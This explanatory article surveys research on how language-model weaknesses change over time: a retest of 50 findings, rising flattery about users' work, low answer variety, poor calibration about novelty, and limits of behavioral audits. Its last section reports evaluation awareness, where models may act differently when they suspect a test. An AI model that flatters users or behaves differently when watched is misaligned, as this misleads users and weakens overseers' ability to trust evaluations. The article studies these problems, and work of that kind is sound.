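In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), the broadest comparison over time, Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers. The models were released between July 2024 and September 2026 and included large and small ones, with and without public weights.

For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against the models' release dates and read off its value for September 30, 2026. They divided this value by the size of the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as it was and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding expired if the result is 0.2 or less. For example, if a user's opinion originally moved a model's ratings by 40 points, the finding expires when the trend falls to 8 points.

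| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Abandoning correct answers when challenged; inventing references; miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Judges' preference for longer answers; some social biases; susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference; uneven random numbers; judges' preference for their own output |

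The verdict depends on a trend, so a finding can be judged expired while some models still show the effect strongly. The retest is therefore compatible with the wide range that Hedrih reports.

The study became known for finding that nearly half of the documented weaknesses vanished, after 16 months on average. Gubailovsky (2026) reports that average in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"). Queen and Zou estimated when a weakness vanished only for those that already had, so the average leaves out the 28 that hadn't. It would be longer if it included the ones among those 28 that eventually vanish. Individual lifetimes varied a lot. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the original report, while a stereotyped way of describing Black women lasted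 more than three years.

The Russian headline also wrongly suggests that the study found a general increase in sycophancy. Six of the study's eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired. The only one that strengthened was about praise that matches the user's preference, and it resembles Papadatos and Freedman's poem test.

So the retest and the companies' figures mostly don't conflict. A test in which users dispute facts would show large improvements over GPT-4o's generation, while a test in which users show the model their own writing could show none. A score that averages the two might or might not show improvement, depending on the mix of prompts. The comparisons also differ. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with its immediate predecessor, while Queen and Zou compared a trend across eight developers with the original result. One company can improve on its last model while the industry's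 models as a whole remain worse than those in a 2023 paper.

One possible reason that models now give in less on disputed facts but flatter users more about their work is that better feedback has been easier to get for the first problem. When a user disputes a fact, the developer often has an answer key, so it can reliably reward the model for keeping its correct answer. Poems and business plans have no answer key, and the people or models who rate the model's comments on them may well favor warm ones.

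Newer models may also resist challenges because they are more capable. They know the answers to old benchmark questions much more firmly, and that certainty alone could keep them from giving in, though it wouldn't help them judge how good a poem is. The retest can't separate the two explanations. It would help to give new models questions that they find as hard as older models found the original ones. If the capability explanation is right, the new models should start giving in again.

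The third finding that strengthened is that models acting as judges prefer their own output. This may matter for future training because developers increasingly use such judges to supply preferences. A judge that favors text like its own adds something close to typicality bias to the reward, so any model trained on its choices would tend to give less varied answers.

### Variety is still low

Requests for something random are the simplest test of variety, because every valid answer is equally good. The growing unevenness that Queen and Zou found in random numbers is easy to reproduce. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a November 2026 experiment on an independent website, asked forty fresh copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all forty answered 37.

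In the next condition, each copy had to pick a number that few other copies would choose. Most looked for a source of randomness and did arithmetic on a session identifier they found in their surroundings. But all the copies had received the same identifier, and 18 of the 40 arrived at 60. When each copy got a private token or could run a command on a computer, their answers matched about as often as random numbers would. So the model could produce varied answers, but it needed outside randomness because its own next-word probabilities were so concentrated.

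Different models often give the same answers. When Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word, 27 of them gave "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Models also tend to cite the same academic references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared bibliographies for the same topics and found that models shared about three citations with human authors, the number expected by chance, but overlapped with one another about twice as often as chance would predict.

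Maximizing reward can explain why a model settles on one of many equally good answers, but not which one it settles on. If luck early in training decided the choice, as it may have when Qwen2.5-3B settled on one of two numbers, different models would end up with different favorites. The favorites these models share suggest a common source, such as similar pretraining text, examples written by the same few models, or raters who share a preference for familiar answers.

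The largest measurement comes from fiction. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. The chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name averaged 7.3%, about what random draws from a list of 14 names would give. "Elara" and "Elias" were especially common. Letting a model reason before writing didn't change which names it favored.

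One cause of this repetition is known for a single open model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in the post-training data. At least some of the repetition thus comes from training examples, as it seems to in Olmo 3's Think line.

Banning the overused names led the models to overuse other names, more of them invented. Another method worked much better, reducing the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes several sets of names with a probability for each. A separate program counts earlier names and favors sets that have appeared less often. Using placeholders and asking for several sets cut repetition by 89%, and adding the count raised the reduction to 95%. The count keeps a record of what the model has already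 written, which a reward for single answers can't include.

Like earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favors certain answers. When asked for a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Raising the temperature is a cruder way to get more varied answers, and it often fails. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They examined the next-word probabilities of 14 other, similar models and found that a few good words had most of the probability, while the many less likely words were a mix of good and bad. A higher temperature moves probability to the less likely words, but much of it goes to ones that ruin the sentence.

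Excluding the least likely words doesn't solve this, since any cutoff strict enough to exclude the bad words also excludes many good ones. These losses compound over a text. If the cutoff discards 20% of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, remain. Larger models ranked words only slightly better. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues required that 80% of the retained words be good, the share of good continuations kept was low at every model size and didn't rise steadily with size, so scale alone seems unlikely to restore variety.

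We would expect low variety to persist if the objective causes it and developers have kept the objective, but also if developers have not tried very hard to fix it. Flattery leads to headlines and complaints. Low variety draws less attention because a user who asks a chatbot once for a random city cannot tell that everyone else got the same one.

### Calibration is mostly unreported

No comparison like Stanford's exists for calibration, and developers have published little about it since OpenAI's figures for GPT-4. Outsiders can still ask a model how sure it is, but that measures only its stated confidence.

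Lenz, a website, asked five models to rate claims on a five-step scale from true to false and to give their confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings were not all the same on 63% of the 997 claims that all five models rated. On 23%, at least two models were two or more steps apart, for example "true" and "mixed." The models were still highly confident about the great majority of claims, and their confidence barely predicted where they would disagree.

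These figures are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they appear. If only one of the five models was wrong on each claim in the 23%, those disagreements would account for an average error rate under 5%, and high confidence would be mostly justified. The disagreement rate also misses mistakes that all five models share. A more troubling result is that confidence was a poor guide to which claims were contentious. A user deciding whether to check an answer would learn more by asking a second model than by asking the first how confident it is.

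Expert trials point to a different kind of overconfidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes trials where teams of specialists used the model on difficult biology projects. Anthropic judged the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty." It overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Novelty can't be checked against an answer key, and users may be pleased to hear that their idea is original, so this could be partly sycophancy. The trials weren't designed to separate sycophancy from overconfidence.

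### What better scores can't settle

Even when a released model really improves, the cause is rarely clear. Between versions, the developer may have changed the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples, the reward, the strength of optimization and the hidden instructions that precede each chat. Developers also make some changes without renaming the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API endpoint, an address through which programs reach a model, twice within two months and found a complete reversal in behavior. A study based on the first test alone would soon have been wrong about the model.

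Slow publication adds to the problem. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o alone. Many of the training experiments on sycophancy also used small or old models. These experiments can still show how a mechanism works, but not how large its effect is in current assistants.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize that they are being tested. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, an investigation of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness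 changed behavior, or in which direction. A low sycophancy score from such an audit could therefore partly reflect how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

Models can also have information about real users that test prompts lack. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of how models respond when they have a record of earlier conversations. This context made a model more likely to mirror a user's political perspective only if it revealed something about that perspective. Users said the models identified their views correctly about half the time. A standard test starts with an empty conversation, so it would miss this effect, which has more chances to occur when assistants retain more information about their users.

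Finally, training can improve behavior on the kind of prompt it covers and leave behavior on other prompts unchanged. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The split that Queen and Zou found within sycophancy may be an example. Researchers have published tests of whether models give in to "Are you sure?" since at least 2023, so developers have had years to train against that challenge. If they did so directly, there is little reason to expect the same training to make a model more candid about a user's poem. Researchers could check this by writing new tests that pressure models in unfamiliar ways, keeping them private, and seeing whether models that improved on the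 old tests also do better on the new ones.
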